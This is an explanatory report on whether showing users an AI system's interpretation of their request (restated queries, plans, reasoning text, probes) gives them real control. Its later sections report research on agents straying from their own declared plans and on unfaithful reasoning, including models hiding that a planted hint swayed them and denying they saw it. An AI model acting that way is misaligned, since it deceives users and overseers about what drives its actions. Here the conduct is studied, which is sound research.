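# Showing users how an AI system interpreted their request: does it improve control?

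## How a system interprets a request and what it can show of it

People now use ordinary language to ask AI systems to query a database, write a report or make a picture. The system acts on its *interpretation*, which is what it takes the request to mean, including any gaps it fills in by itself. A *misinterpretation* is an interpretation that differs from what the user wanted. Many systems show the user a *displayed interpretation*, which is any indication of how they interpreted the request, such as a restated question or a plan. This is meant to let users correct misinterpretations, but it works only if the display matches what the system acts on, the user notices the error and can correct it, and the correction changes the outcome.

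### One request, several answers

Suppose that in October 2026 a sales manager types "show me our best customers last quarter", and that the company's orders from July to September come to this:

| Customer | Orders | Total value | Later refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Marine | 2 | $84,000 | $70,000 |
| Pinto Foods | 5 | $41,000 | $0 |
| Weir & Co | 38 | $19,000 | $0 |
| Tanaka Print | 22 | $12,000 | $0 |

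"Best" could mean the customers who spent the most or the ones who ordered most often. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the two readings differ in a single line:

```sql
-- best = highest revenue
SELECT customer FROM orders
WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'
GROUP BY customer
ORDER BY SUM(amount) DESC
LIMIT 2;

-- best = most orders
SELECT customer FROM orders
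WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2026-07-01' AND '2026-09-30'
GROUP BY customer
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC
LIMIT 2;
```

The first query returns Harlow Marine and Pinto Foods, while the second returns Weir & Co and Tanaka Print. If the system subtracts refunds from revenue, the answer becomes Pinto Foods and Weir & Co. "Last quarter" is also ambiguous. If the company's fiscal year starts in February, its last complete fiscal quarter ran from May to July, which excludes orders from August and September. These three choices alone (revenue or orders, calendar or fiscal quarter, refunds counted or not) allow eight different queries, and the limit of two names was also a guess.

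Some requests leave out facts about the user's own situation. "Our" may mean the whole company or the manager's own sales region, and the orders table does not record who is typing. *ABISS* (2026), a test of systems that turn questions into SQL, has a category called "missing user knowledge" for facts that are not in the database but that the user could supply if asked.

*Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) defines a request as ambiguous when at least two formal expressions are valid readings of it and produce different results on the database at hand. By that definition, the manager's request would stop being ambiguous in any quarter when the biggest spenders also placed the most orders, even though it would be no clearer what the manager meant.

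None of the queries above is faulty, and each returns plausible names, so the user may never learn that there was a choice. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, use the term "silent choice" for a choice that the system makes without telling the user. Their example is a request for "the average rental price per day" of some films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six. Averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50.

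### From parsing to language models

Early systems for questioning a database in English interpreted each question in a series of visible steps. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) illustrates this with a simplified version of Lunar, a system that answered questions about the chemistry of moon rocks. The program first uses a grammar to split "which rock contains magnesium" into a noun phrase ("which rock") and a verb phrase ("contains magnesium"), and then splits each phrase into single words. The resulting tree is the *parse* of the sentence. A second set of rules then translates the tree piece by piece. "Which" becomes "for every X", "rock" becomes "X is a rock", and "contains magnesium" becomes "X contains magnesium". Together, the pieces form a query that prints every X meeting both conditions. Researchers call the whole process of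 turning a sentence into a formal expression *semantic parsing*.

Such a system could not interpret "best customers" until somebody had defined it. Androutsopoulos and colleagues give the example of "large company", which may mean a company with high sales or one with many employees. Some systems therefore required definitions in advance. When setting up one of them, Ldc-1, the installer had to list every adjective that could stand before a noun, then define each pair in terms of the database. The manager might disagree with the installer's definition of a best customer, but anyone with access could look it up.

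These systems still misread people. One program, asked for the "titles of employees in los angeles", reported the state each employee worked in, because it had matched "in" to the postal code for Indiana. That mistake is easy to spot, but Androutsopoulos and colleagues also warned that a program may choose a legitimate reading the user did not have in mind, and the user cannot tell that the answer belongs to a different question.

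A *language model* works differently. It has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, which is called its *prompt*. When a company connects one to its database, the prompt typically contains the manager's request and a description of the tables, and the model's continuation is an SQL query. The model needs no grammar and no entry for "best customer". It writes `SUM` or `COUNT` when it reaches the point in the query that requires one of them. If the manager instead pastes the orders into a chat window, the model can reply with two names and no query. In both cases, the model can answer without first producing a separate interpretation that a person could inspect.

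Language models tend to settle on one preferred reading of an ambiguous request, as Saparina and Lapata note, rather than lay out the alternatives. In the method they propose, one model writes out the possible meanings in plain English, and a second adds any that the first missed, before a third turns each meaning into SQL.

### Five kinds of display

A system built on a language model can show the user several sorts of thing, and they differ in how close they come to the choice that matters. For the manager's request they might look like this:

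| Display | What the manager might see | When the system produces it | Can the manager edit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement or formal query | "Top two customers by total order value, 1 July to 30 September, refunds not subtracted", or the SQL itself | Before the result, or afterwards from the finished query | Often in part, through filters, code or a reworded question |
| Plan of steps | "1. Collect orders from 1 July to 30 September. 2. Add up the value per customer. 3. Write a page on the top two." | Before the work | Yes, if the system waits for approval |
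| Reworded prompt | "List the two customers with the highest total order value in July–September 2026, with a short comment on each." | Before the work, though it may reach the user only with the result | Only if the system pauses before using it |
| Reasoning text | "Best probably means revenue. The amount column holds order values, so add those up." | During the work | Usually not; the manager can reply to it |
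| Readout of internal activations | A gauge for "best" that points to revenue and away from number of orders | During the work | Only with an added control that changes the activations |

**Restatements and formal queries** are the oldest of these. A system called Tqa translated its finished SQL back into English and showed it to the user, so that a mistake at any earlier stage would show in the wording. Current products often write the restatement before the SQL. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst* documentation describes a tool that answers questions about business data. In its example, a user asks about revenue growth in Asia in 2021 and then asks, "What about North America?" The tool expands the follow-up into a full question and generates SQL from it. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API*, the guide for programmers, shows a reply containing a sentence that begins "We interpreted your question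 as" and the SQL statement. An application can show the user both before running the query.

A restatement can repeat a vague word from the request. For example, "the best customers between 1 July and 30 September 2026" specifies the dates but doesn't define "best". The SQL has to use a definite measure, such as `SUM` or `COUNT`, but only someone who reads SQL can tell which one the system chose.

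Genie, a comparable tool from the data company Databricks, shows its interpretation with the answer. Databricks' guide *Use a Genie space to explore business data* says that the user can open the generated query and change the values of any filters to get a different result. A manager could correct the dates of the quarter that way. The choice between revenue and number of orders is not a filter, so the manager would have to edit the question or ask again to change it. The same guide lists "What are the best sales regions?" among the questions Genie cannot answer, and "Which sales regions generated the most profit?" among those it can. *Natural Language Interfaces with Fine-Grained User Interaction* (Su, Awadallah and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way to make such corrections easier for commands to web services. It builds the formal command out of small separate predictions, so that the system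 can show each one and the user can correct it without changing the rest.

**Plans** are mostly used by *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as web search or a database connection. An agent can work for many minutes before it delivers anything, so an early look is more useful. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT proposes a research plan that the user can modify before the research begins, and the user can interrupt later to change the focus. An activity history remains afterwards, but by then the report is finished. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes a similar process, with one button to edit the plan and another to start. However, a plan is a list of actions, and it shows the system's interpretation only if a step spells it out. "Identify the best customers" is a valid step, but it doesn't define "best",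 so the manager has no interpretation to correct.

A **reworded prompt** is the text produced when one model rewrites a user's request before another model or tool carries it out. OpenAI's documentation for image generation gives the example of a request for a tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", where it is not entirely clear whose scarf it is. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is warm, none of which was in the request. The model revises the prompt before the image is generated, but the system returns the revised text in the same record as the finished image. A user who doesn't want the animals to look friendly can write a new prompt, but the model will revise that too.

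Text research can work the same way. OpenAI's *Deep research*, which is older than the help page, describes how ChatGPT's research feature uses a model to turn the user's question and any clarifications into a longer prompt for the research model. Developers who use the research models directly have to add that step themselves if they want it, and they could let the user edit the longer prompt before the research starts.

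**Reasoning texts** are the working that many language models write out before answering. In Genie they appear as "Thinking steps", which the user can expand once the analysis is complete. Databricks describes the procedure as picking out the relevant columns and instructions, planning the SQL and then combining the parts into one query. It recommends reading the steps to check that the results fit the user's purpose. Often only the reasoning text shows both an assumption and an alternative that the model passed over. Researchers disagree about how far these texts reflect what determines the answer.

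**A readout of internal activations** can show how a model interpreted a request without the model having to describe it. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and any interpretation of "best" that affects the answer has to pass through them. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one property from those numbers, and show its output as a label or gauge. The designer has to choose that property beforehand, so a gauge built to distinguish revenue from number of orders would show nothing about refunds.

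### Explaining an answer and asking a question

"Harlow Marine comes first because it placed a $70,000 order in August" explains a result after the system has settled on a meaning for the request. The explanation may be entirely correct under the revenue reading, but a manager who wanted the most frequent buyers could find it sensible and leave with the wrong list. A displayed interpretation shows the earlier step, in which the system took "best" to mean "highest total order value".

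A clarifying question leaves that step to the user. Blanchon and Fais, in *Asking Users About What They Mean*, studied dialogues of this kind in the 1990s. One of their sentences was "I want to check in to the hotel", which nearly always means registering there but could mean investigating the place. *AmbiSQL* (2025) describes a database system that picks out ambiguous phrases and asks a multiple-choice question about each, so the user doesn't need to know SQL. When Cortex Analyst finds a question ambiguous, it returns a list of suggested questions it can answer instead of SQL. Genie may ask a follow-up question when it cannot generate an answer.

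Clarifying questions depend on the system detecting that a request is ambiguous. If it treats "best" as clear, it doesn't ask. A formal query records the choice of `SUM` whether or not the system flagged it as a choice, so displaying the query can expose a misinterpretation that the system would never have asked about. A question also takes up the user's time even when the system would have guessed right, while a display lets the work go ahead on that guess unless the user objects.

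A middle option is to answer more than one reading. In "List all employees in the division making shoes", either the division or the employees may be making the shoes. Androutsopoulos and colleagues say the system can paraphrase both readings and ask the user to pick, or print both answers and mark which reading each belongs to. Saparina and Lapata favour offering several interpretations because it interrupts the user less. The manager would get one list headed "by revenue" and another headed "by number of orders", and could take the right one without a further exchange. But the quarter and the refunds are also open to interpretation, so covering every combination would take eight lists, and the system would still have to decide which choices are worth showing.

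## Seeing an interpretation, feeling in control and having control

Suppose the manager wanted the customers who order most often, but the system shows "Top two customers by total order value" before it runs the query. Whether she feels in control is a separate question from whether she then gets the right names.

### Four premises

The argument that displaying an interpretation improves control needs four premises:

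1. *Fidelity*: the displayed interpretation is the one that governs what the system does. If the screen shows "by total order value" while the query counts orders, the manager is checking the wrong thing.
2. *Detection*: the user notices when a displayed interpretation is wrong. The manager has to read the line and realise that total value isn't what she meant by "best".
3. *Correction*: the user can say or set what the interpretation should have been. "By number of orders" would do it. "Our most loyal customers" might not.
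4. *Effect*: the correction changes the outcome as intended. The system has to count orders and return Weir & Co and Tanaka Print, and it must not shift the dates while doing so.

If all four premises hold for a given misinterpretation, the user gets the result she wanted. This division is the report's own, and none of the studies below uses it. It helps because the premises fail for different reasons. An engineer can test fidelity without recruiting users, whereas detection depends on what the user knows and how carefully she reads.

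A user has control, in this sense, when the result depends on what they want. The manager wants frequent buyers and gets Weir & Co and Tanaka Print, but if she had wanted big spenders, she would have gotten Harlow Marine and Pinto Foods. *Steering* is changing what a system does in the direction the user intends, not just seeing what it does. *Felt control* is how much control users report having, regardless of how much influence they have.

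Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) make a similar distinction in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers, and complain that the field of human-computer interaction often blurs it. They use "agency" for starting an action on purpose and for the experience of directing outcomes, and "control" for the concrete commands and mechanisms that carry out an intention. The four premises require more than a mechanism, since somebody also has to know when to use it.

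### Norman's gulfs and intervenability

Donald Norman, a writer on design and usability, described using a device as a cycle in which a person turns a goal into an action and then judges the outcome against the goal. *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026) summarises two places where this cycle can break down. The *gulf of execution* is the difficulty of matching an intention to the available actions. The *gulf of evaluation* is the difficulty of interpreting the system's output in relation to the goal. A manager querying a database without AI may know that she wants to find frequent buyers but not how to write the SQL, which is a problem of execution. If a colleague writes the query and hands her two names, she has a problem of evaluation, because she can't tell from the names what question the query answered.

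Natural language seems to remove the first difficulty, since anyone can type a sentence. But *From Prompts to Worlds* points out that Norman developed his cycle for interfaces where people select from known actions and get feedback they can interpret fairly easily. Someone who types a request specifies an outcome and leaves the method open. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) describes the same change from the system's side. Older programs that inferred what a user wanted chose from a bounded set of possibilities, such as a library of plans. Current systems often have no such list, so a designer cannot simply show users the alternatives and mark the one the system picked.

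Some researchers therefore add a third gulf. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the "gulf of envisioning", a term from Subramonyam and colleagues (2024) for the difficulty of picturing what a model could produce and what instructions would produce it. Designers who ask a model to generate an app screen face a version of this problem. According to *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026), they have to decide which aspects of a checkout page, for example, to specify, and then describe visual qualities that often have no exact name. The two original gulfs also make each other worse as the designer goes back and forth with the model, perhaps because a designer who misjudges why a result is wrong will try to fix the wrong thing in the next prompt.

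A displayed interpretation mainly narrows the gulf of evaluation. It helps with detection, because the manager can compare one sentence with what she meant instead of working backwards from two company names. Correction belongs to the gulf of execution. Fidelity and effect fit less easily, because Norman's gulfs describe difficulties that people have in using a system, while these two conditions concern whether what people see and set has any connection to what the system does. People can assume that connection with an ordinary light switch, but not with a plan that a language model wrote.

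Work on *intervenability* comes closer to covering all four. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses a definition from Herrmann's earlier work with Schmidt, in which an intervention is a user action that temporarily changes the behaviour of an automated process. The running example is a self-parking car. The driver might pause it while a group of small children walks past. If she sees it about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, she can take over the steering or tell the car to change direction earlier for this one manoeuvre. The car continues parking after an intervention, which it would not do after an emergency stop.

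According to Herrmann, an interface for this must show people selected parts of the process, present or suggest possible steps, and offer controls that people can easily start, finish and sometimes undo. Herrmann treats reviewing and intervening as inseparable, because someone who sees that something is going wrong has to be able to react.

Users can reject or modify a decision about a single case, but changing the data or rules behind it is more demanding. The manager could throw the list away, replace the names by hand, or redefine "best" as number of orders. Only the last option corrects the interpretation, and only that option would still help if the list had 500 names.

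Herrmann adds that users need to know where to intervene. A driver whose car heads for the tree should know whether the car has no sensor for such soil or has misread its data, because the remedies differ. Likewise, a manager who gets the wrong names may blame the definition of "best" when the dates are wrong. Herrmann also wants interventions to be exceptions. If users have to intervene repeatedly, the organisation should replace or reconfigure the system, and no display makes up for the need to keep intervening.

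### Hard cases

With a read-only display, the manager sees "by total order value" above the finished list but has nothing to click. She can still refuse to use the list, which could stop her from sending Harlow Marine a thank-you present by mistake, but refusing doesn't get her the right list. If she can also type a new request, she can correct the interpretation that way, and the display will have helped her choose her words. So knowing that the display is read-only isn't enough to tell whether the user has control, because another part of the screen may let her make corrections.

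An editable plan that the system ignores is worse. The manager changes "add up the value per customer" to "count the orders per customer" and presses start, but the agent adds up the values anyway. The plan was faithful when she read it, and she noticed and corrected the error, but her correction had no effect. The edited plan is also no longer faithful, because it doesn't describe what the system is doing. She probably feels more in control than she would have without a plan, and she has less reason to check the names because she thinks she has dealt with the problem.

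Users can also steer the system without seeing an interpretation. The manager gets Harlow Marine and Pinto Foods with no explanation, remembers that Harlow Marine placed only two orders, and asks again "by number of orders". A display is therefore not necessary for control. A fair test compares what people achieve with the display to what they achieve by just looking at results and rewording their requests.

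Many language models can give different answers to the same request, so an edit may seem to have worked when rerunning the original request would also have changed the list. To check whether the edit caused the change, one has to rerun the request without it and compare the results.

### How much a display repairs and how much it spoils

The figures in this example are invented. A system misinterprets 10% of requests. In 95% of those cases its display shows the interpretation it is acting on. Users notice half of the errors they could see, manage to state the right interpretation for 80% of the errors they notice, and get the intended change from 90% of those corrections. The repaired share of misinterpretations, *r*, is then

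`r = 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.342`

or about 34%. For 10,000 requests the numbers run as follows:

| Stage | Requests |
|---|---|
| The system misinterprets the request | 1,000 |
| The display shows the misinterpretation | 950 |
| The user notices it | 475 |
| The user states the right interpretation | 380 |
| The correction takes effect | 342 |
| Still wrong at the end | 658 |

The display reduces the error rate from 10% to 6.6%, so about two thirds of the errors remain, even though three of the four conditions hold at least 80% of the time. Because *r* is a product of probabilities, it can't be larger than the smallest of them. With detection at 50%, only half of the misinterpretations would be repaired even if the other three conditions always held. Raising detection alone to 75% would bring *r* to 51%, whereas perfect fidelity alone would bring it to 36%.

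The example has so far assumed that users change only wrong interpretations, but they may also change correct ones. Suppose the manager needs the list for a bonus scheme that runs on calendar quarters. She reads "1 July to 30 September", remembers that the company's fiscal year starts in February, and wrongly changes the dates to the fiscal quarter. Let *s* be the share of correct interpretations that users spoil in this way. If *s* is 5%, users spoil 450 of the 9,000 requests that the system had understood, which brings the total number of errors to 658 + 450 = 1,108. The error rate is then 11.1%, higher than with no display.

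The break-even point follows from comparing the two error rates. If *m* is the share of requests that the system misinterprets, the error rate is *m* without the display and *m*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *m*)*s* with it. Setting them equal gives

`s = m·r / (1 − m)`

In the example this is 0.0342 / 0.9, or 3.8%, so a display makes things worse if users spoil more than about one in 26 correct interpretations.

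The break-even spoiling rate falls as systems get better at understanding requests. If the system misinterprets only 2% of requests and *r* stays the same, the break-even rate is 0.7%. If users still spoil 5% of correct interpretations, the display would raise the error rate from 2% to 6.2%. Even if the display led users to repair every misinterpretation, it would increase errors overall if they spoiled more than about 2% of correct interpretations.

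People can make a system's output worse by changing it. Participants in research on AI agents turned good plans into worse ones, and forecasting studies going back to the early 1980s have often found that people make a formula's predictions less accurate when they adjust them. But the forecasting studies can't be used to estimate how often users would make a displayed interpretation worse, because a forecaster is guessing at a fact about the world, while a user is usually the best authority on what she meant.

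Several assumptions lie behind the calculation, and changing them moves the result a good deal.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. If a misinterpretation does five times as much harm as a spoiled request, as it might when the system is about to delete records, the break-even rate is five times higher, or 19% in the first example. At ten seconds per display, users would also spend nearly five minutes reading for each misinterpretation they repair, and about 24 minutes when the system misinterprets only 2% of requests.

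The calculation also assumes that users repair no misinterpretations without the display. If they would have caught 15% of them from the results alone, the display adds only the other 19 percentage points, and the break-even rate falls from 3.8% to 2.1%.

Finally, multiplying the four figures assumes that the conditions are independent, and they may well not be. Suppose half of the misinterpretations concern dates, where users notice 90% of the errors and can correct all of those they notice. The other half concern definitions, where users notice 10% and can correct 60% of those. The averages for the two kinds of error are still 50% for noticing and 80% for correcting, but the errors that users notice are now mostly ones they can fix, so *r* rises from 34% to 41%. The multiplication is exact only if each figure is measured on the cases that passed the previous stage, so an estimate of *r*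 that takes detection from one experiment and correction from another can be far off.

### Controls and explanations with nothing behind them

The manager whose plan was ignored felt in control but wasn't. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) deliberately created that situation for social media feeds. In an interview study and an online study, people used an experimental feed with some control settings that worked and others that behaved randomly. They were more satisfied with their feed when a control was present, whether or not it worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often held themselves responsible, with both the working and the random controls.

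That last finding is the more worrying one for displayed interpretations, because a user who blames her own wording will try other words instead of reporting that the edit box is broken.

The effect is well known, but its size is much less certain. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, put the original gain from a placebo slider at about one point on a seven-point satisfaction scale. In their own main experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds in one of five conditions. Two conditions had no setting and showed posts either chronologically or shuffled. The other three had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, an identical-looking slider that showed random portions of the feed, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two conditions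 was 0.13 points on the same scale, and the data were compatible with no difference.

This is partly because most people ignored the controls. Of the 226 participants who had the placebo slider, 64 used it. Among those 64, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and satisfaction rose slightly. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from people's expectations of the slider, since neither swapping threads nor shuffling the feed noticeably affected satisfaction.

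They also suggest a mundane explanation for the larger effect in 2018. Participants then saw ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider gave them more to read and may have improved their feed in ways unrelated to popularity. Similarly, someone who edits a step in a plan and runs the task again gets a new report, and may like it better for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) report in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that, across 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win unless it really improved their odds. Psychologists had long believed that even a choice between lottery tickets with identical odds had this effect. The experiments tested whether people expect better outcomes, which is a narrower question than whether they feel in control. Still, together with the 2025 retest, they are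 evidence against the idea that any button will convince people that they are in control. Only the logical point of the placebo studies still stands. A slider that shuffles posts gives no control over their popularity, so any sense of control it produces cannot be evidence of actual control.

Text can have a similar effect to a dead control. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) borrowed the idea for *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* from an experiment at a library photocopier. In that experiment, 60% of people let a stranger go first if he gave no reason, 93% if he asked "because I have to make copies", and 94% if he gave a real reason, that he was in a rush. For their own study, Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals for a fictional mother with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw sentences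 such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

Participants' median rating of their trust in the algorithm and its recommendations was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with the empty explanations and 5 with the real ones. The empty explanations were also nearly as effective as the real ones at making people feel that they understood how the app worked.

Behaviour changed as well. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the instructions said that the mother liked salad least and would rather eat something else if that did not affect the result too much. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four out of ten did in each of the other groups. A displayed interpretation is supposed to have the opposite effect and help people notice when the system has neglected what they asked for.

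Each group had only ten people, all with a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically. The empty explanations also had some content. One claimed that the user would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and some of those who took the salad gave the mother's result as their reason. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found nearly the opposite when they asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. The explanations shown sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction, and a smaller share of the people who saw them followed the AI than of those who saw none. Participants tended to go with their own intuition. The results may differ because people have opinions about a song contest but mostly not about calculating calories.

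### What felt control is worth

Even an illusory feeling of control does users some good if it makes them willing to use a system that serves them well.

The best evidence for this concerns forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) note that people often abandon a formula after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own mistakes are larger. In their first study, 288 participants estimated how 20 real high-school students had scored on a standardised maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model and were told that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group could either use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all. A second could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20. The fourth saw the forecasts and could use them however they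 liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. In a second study, this preference was about as strong when they could make only small adjustments as when they could make larger ones. Dietvorst and colleagues interpreted this as a desire for some control rather than for more control. In a third study, participants who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, had a higher opinion of the model and were more likely to choose it again.

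Here, a little control benefited people, mostly by getting them to accept the model's help. That benefit depended on the model being better than they were. Their adjustments may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but tight limits on the adjustments kept any loss small, and over time people with limited adjustments did better than those who could adjust freely.

The statistical model predicted test scores better than the participants did, but the system has no such advantage over the manager in working out what she meant by "best". A control that lets her move the dates by ten days but not change the ranking might make her happier with the tool, as the slight adjustments did for the forecasters. She would still get the biggest spenders. Limiting users to small changes protects a forecast from their errors, but it may prevent them from making the one change an interpretation needs.

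Hsu and colleagues note that some people defend pedestrian-crossing and lift buttons that do nothing, on the grounds that the stakes are low and the buttons provide a sense of control. They think this reasoning rarely holds for settings that claim to adjust what people read, because users have different goals and may rely on the result to judge how popular something is. They also warn that trust can collapse once people discover that the settings do nothing. The manager's list is more like the feed than a lift button, because she will act on it and won't see anything on the screen later to show that the edit had no effect.

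Feeling in control is therefore worth having alongside real control, and it can be very useful when people would otherwise refuse a good tool. It becomes a problem when people feel more in control than they are, because those who believe they have fixed an error tend to stop looking for it.

### Measuring control

Much research on AI interfaces relies on questionnaires, which have trouble measuring even the feeling of control. Hsu and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with "I felt in control" and with "The feed was the result of forces I couldn't control", which was reverse-scored. Answers to the two correlated at only 0.36. They suspect that people who left the slider alone took control to mean being able to act, while people who used it took control to mean having changed the feed. In follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users, participants who had a slider but never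 touched it did report more control, though they were no more satisfied.

The following measures differ in what they can establish:

| What researchers measure | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Agreement with "I felt in control"; ratings of satisfaction, trust or understanding | Felt control and related attitudes |
| Willingness to use the system again | Acceptance |
| Number of edits or clicks | Use of the controls, whether or not the edits were right or worked |
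| Agreement between the displayed interpretation and the query or steps that the system ran | Fidelity |
| Share of wrong interpretations that users flag, alongside the share of right ones they flag by mistake | Detection |
| Share of noticed errors for which users state the right interpretation | Correction |
| Difference between a run with the user's edit and a run without it | Effect |
| Share of final results that match a goal fixed in advance, with and without the display | Control |

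For example, users' ratings of a dashboard showing how a chatbot internally represented them belong in the top row, no matter how enthusiastic.

People's own reports of improvement aren't conclusive evidence either. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 21 researchers tried out their interview questions on simulated interviewees, inspected how the system had built those interviewees, and then revised their questions. How much they thought their questions had improved only partly matched the documented revisions.

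For the last row of the table, the experimenter has to know what the user wanted, and the simplest way to ensure that is to assign the goal. An experimenter could give 200 people the manager's sentence to type, tell half of them that they want the biggest spenders and the other half that they want the most frequent buyers, and connect them all to a system that always interprets "best" as revenue. If nobody rewords the request, 100 people get the right list without a display. With a display that works as in the calculation above, about 34 of the other 100 would also get the right list, but the total would fall by however many of the first 100 changed a correct interpretation to a wrong one. If the display had an edit box that did nothing, the count would stay at 100, whatever people wrote in the questionnaire. Eiband and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation as a baseline in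 studies of explanations, and an edit box that does nothing would serve as that baseline in studies of displayed interpretations.

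## Whether the interpretation shown is the one the system acts on

If an edit box does nothing, the manager is checking text that doesn't affect her list. The same can happen without an edit box, whenever a system displays one interpretation and acts on another. How likely this is depends on how the displayed text is connected to what the system does. A database has to execute the query it receives, but an agent can depart from its plan, and a language model can write out sensible reasoning and still reach its answer some other way.

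### A query and its restatement

An executed query is faithful by construction. The database receives nothing else, so if the query contains the line

```sql
ORDER BY SUM(amount) DESC
```

the customers who spent the most come first, whatever anybody intended. The line doesn't reveal why the model chose `SUM`. Perhaps an earlier message mentioned revenue. But the manager can do without the reason as long as she can see what "best" turned into.

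If she doesn't read SQL, she depends on a restatement, which may not be accurate. Suppose the system runs the line above but tells her it is listing "the two customers with the most orders". She wants frequent buyers, so she approves, and gets Harlow Marine, which ordered twice. The mismatch would be harder to notice if the restatement said "top customers by order volume", because volume can mean the number of orders or their value, and she would probably read it in the sense she already had in mind.

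Language models make mistakes of this kind. In *Evaluating SQL Understanding in Large Language Models* (2024), Google's Gemini described a query about students in sports tryouts as merely counting the values in one column, without mentioning tryouts. Meta's Llama 3 misread an `ORDER BY` clause in a query about Volvos. These examples are hand-picked and the models date from 2024, so they don't show how common the error is now.

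Fixed rules are a safer way to explain a query than a language model. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) describes a tool that splits a finished query into its parts and translates each one with a template, so the same clause always produces the same wording. It uses a language model only for queries that the rules don't fully cover. For the line above, a template might produce "sort by the sum of amount, highest first", which is clumsy but correct.

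Even a perfect clause-by-clause translation doesn't show what the query leaves out. The query doesn't subtract refunds, and it contains no clause about refunds for a template to translate. The manager would have to notice the omission whether reading the English or the SQL.

### Plans that bind and plans that advise

An agent's plan is usually just text in its prompt. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call such a plan "advisory". The model chooses each action based on the whole prompt, and as error messages and file contents accumulate there, the plan may lose influence. They analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent, most of them with some version of a standard plan to find the relevant files, reproduce the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. Compliance varied by model. For example, GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely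 did anything outside the plan but often skipped phases or did them in the wrong order. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations.

In those runs the developers wrote the plan, but agents also depart from plans they have written themselves. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models plan web-browsing, coding and simulated household tasks and then carry them out one action at a time. A run passed if every step that a program could score appeared among the agent's actions in the declared order, even if the agent also took other actions. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, between 12% and 68% of runs passed. Runs with longer plans passed much less often. With DeepSeek-V4 on one set of web tasks, 39% of runs passed when the plan had four or five steps, but only 6% when it had more than ten.

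These figures don't estimate how often a plan misleads its reader about the interpretation, because the checking program doesn't distinguish departures that change the interpretation from those that don't. An agent should depart from its plan when it meets an unexpected obstacle, and many steps only organise the work. The manager loses nothing if the agent collects the orders and filters them by date in one step instead of two. But she gets the wrong list if it adds up the order values instead of counting the orders per customer.

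Developers can make a plan binding by not letting the model decide the order of the work. Oota and colleagues did this with separate control programs for different kinds of plan, and success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the coding tasks. Some of that gain may have come from extra attempts, since the approach that did best on the household tasks tried several plans and kept the most promising result. Still, binding the agent to its plan evidently didn't have to make it perform worse.

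Binding an agent to the steps it shows the user doesn't help when a step is vague. An agent can follow "identify the best customers" exactly while ranking them by revenue, a criterion the step doesn't mention.

### Two tests for reasoning texts

A reasoning text looks like the cause of the answer because it comes first. Researchers call such a text a *chain of thought*, and call it faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. They have no independent record of that process to compare with the text, so they test faithfulness by changing something and seeing what happens.

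One test plants a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points elsewhere, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the questions where the answer switches to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint.

If the text argues for C on its merits and never mentions the professor, it has left out something that changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they biased models by, for example, attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the examples in the prompt so that the position of the answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the bias. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions later cases in which a reasoning model, trained to write out long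 reasoning before it answers, denied seeing any hint even though it used one.

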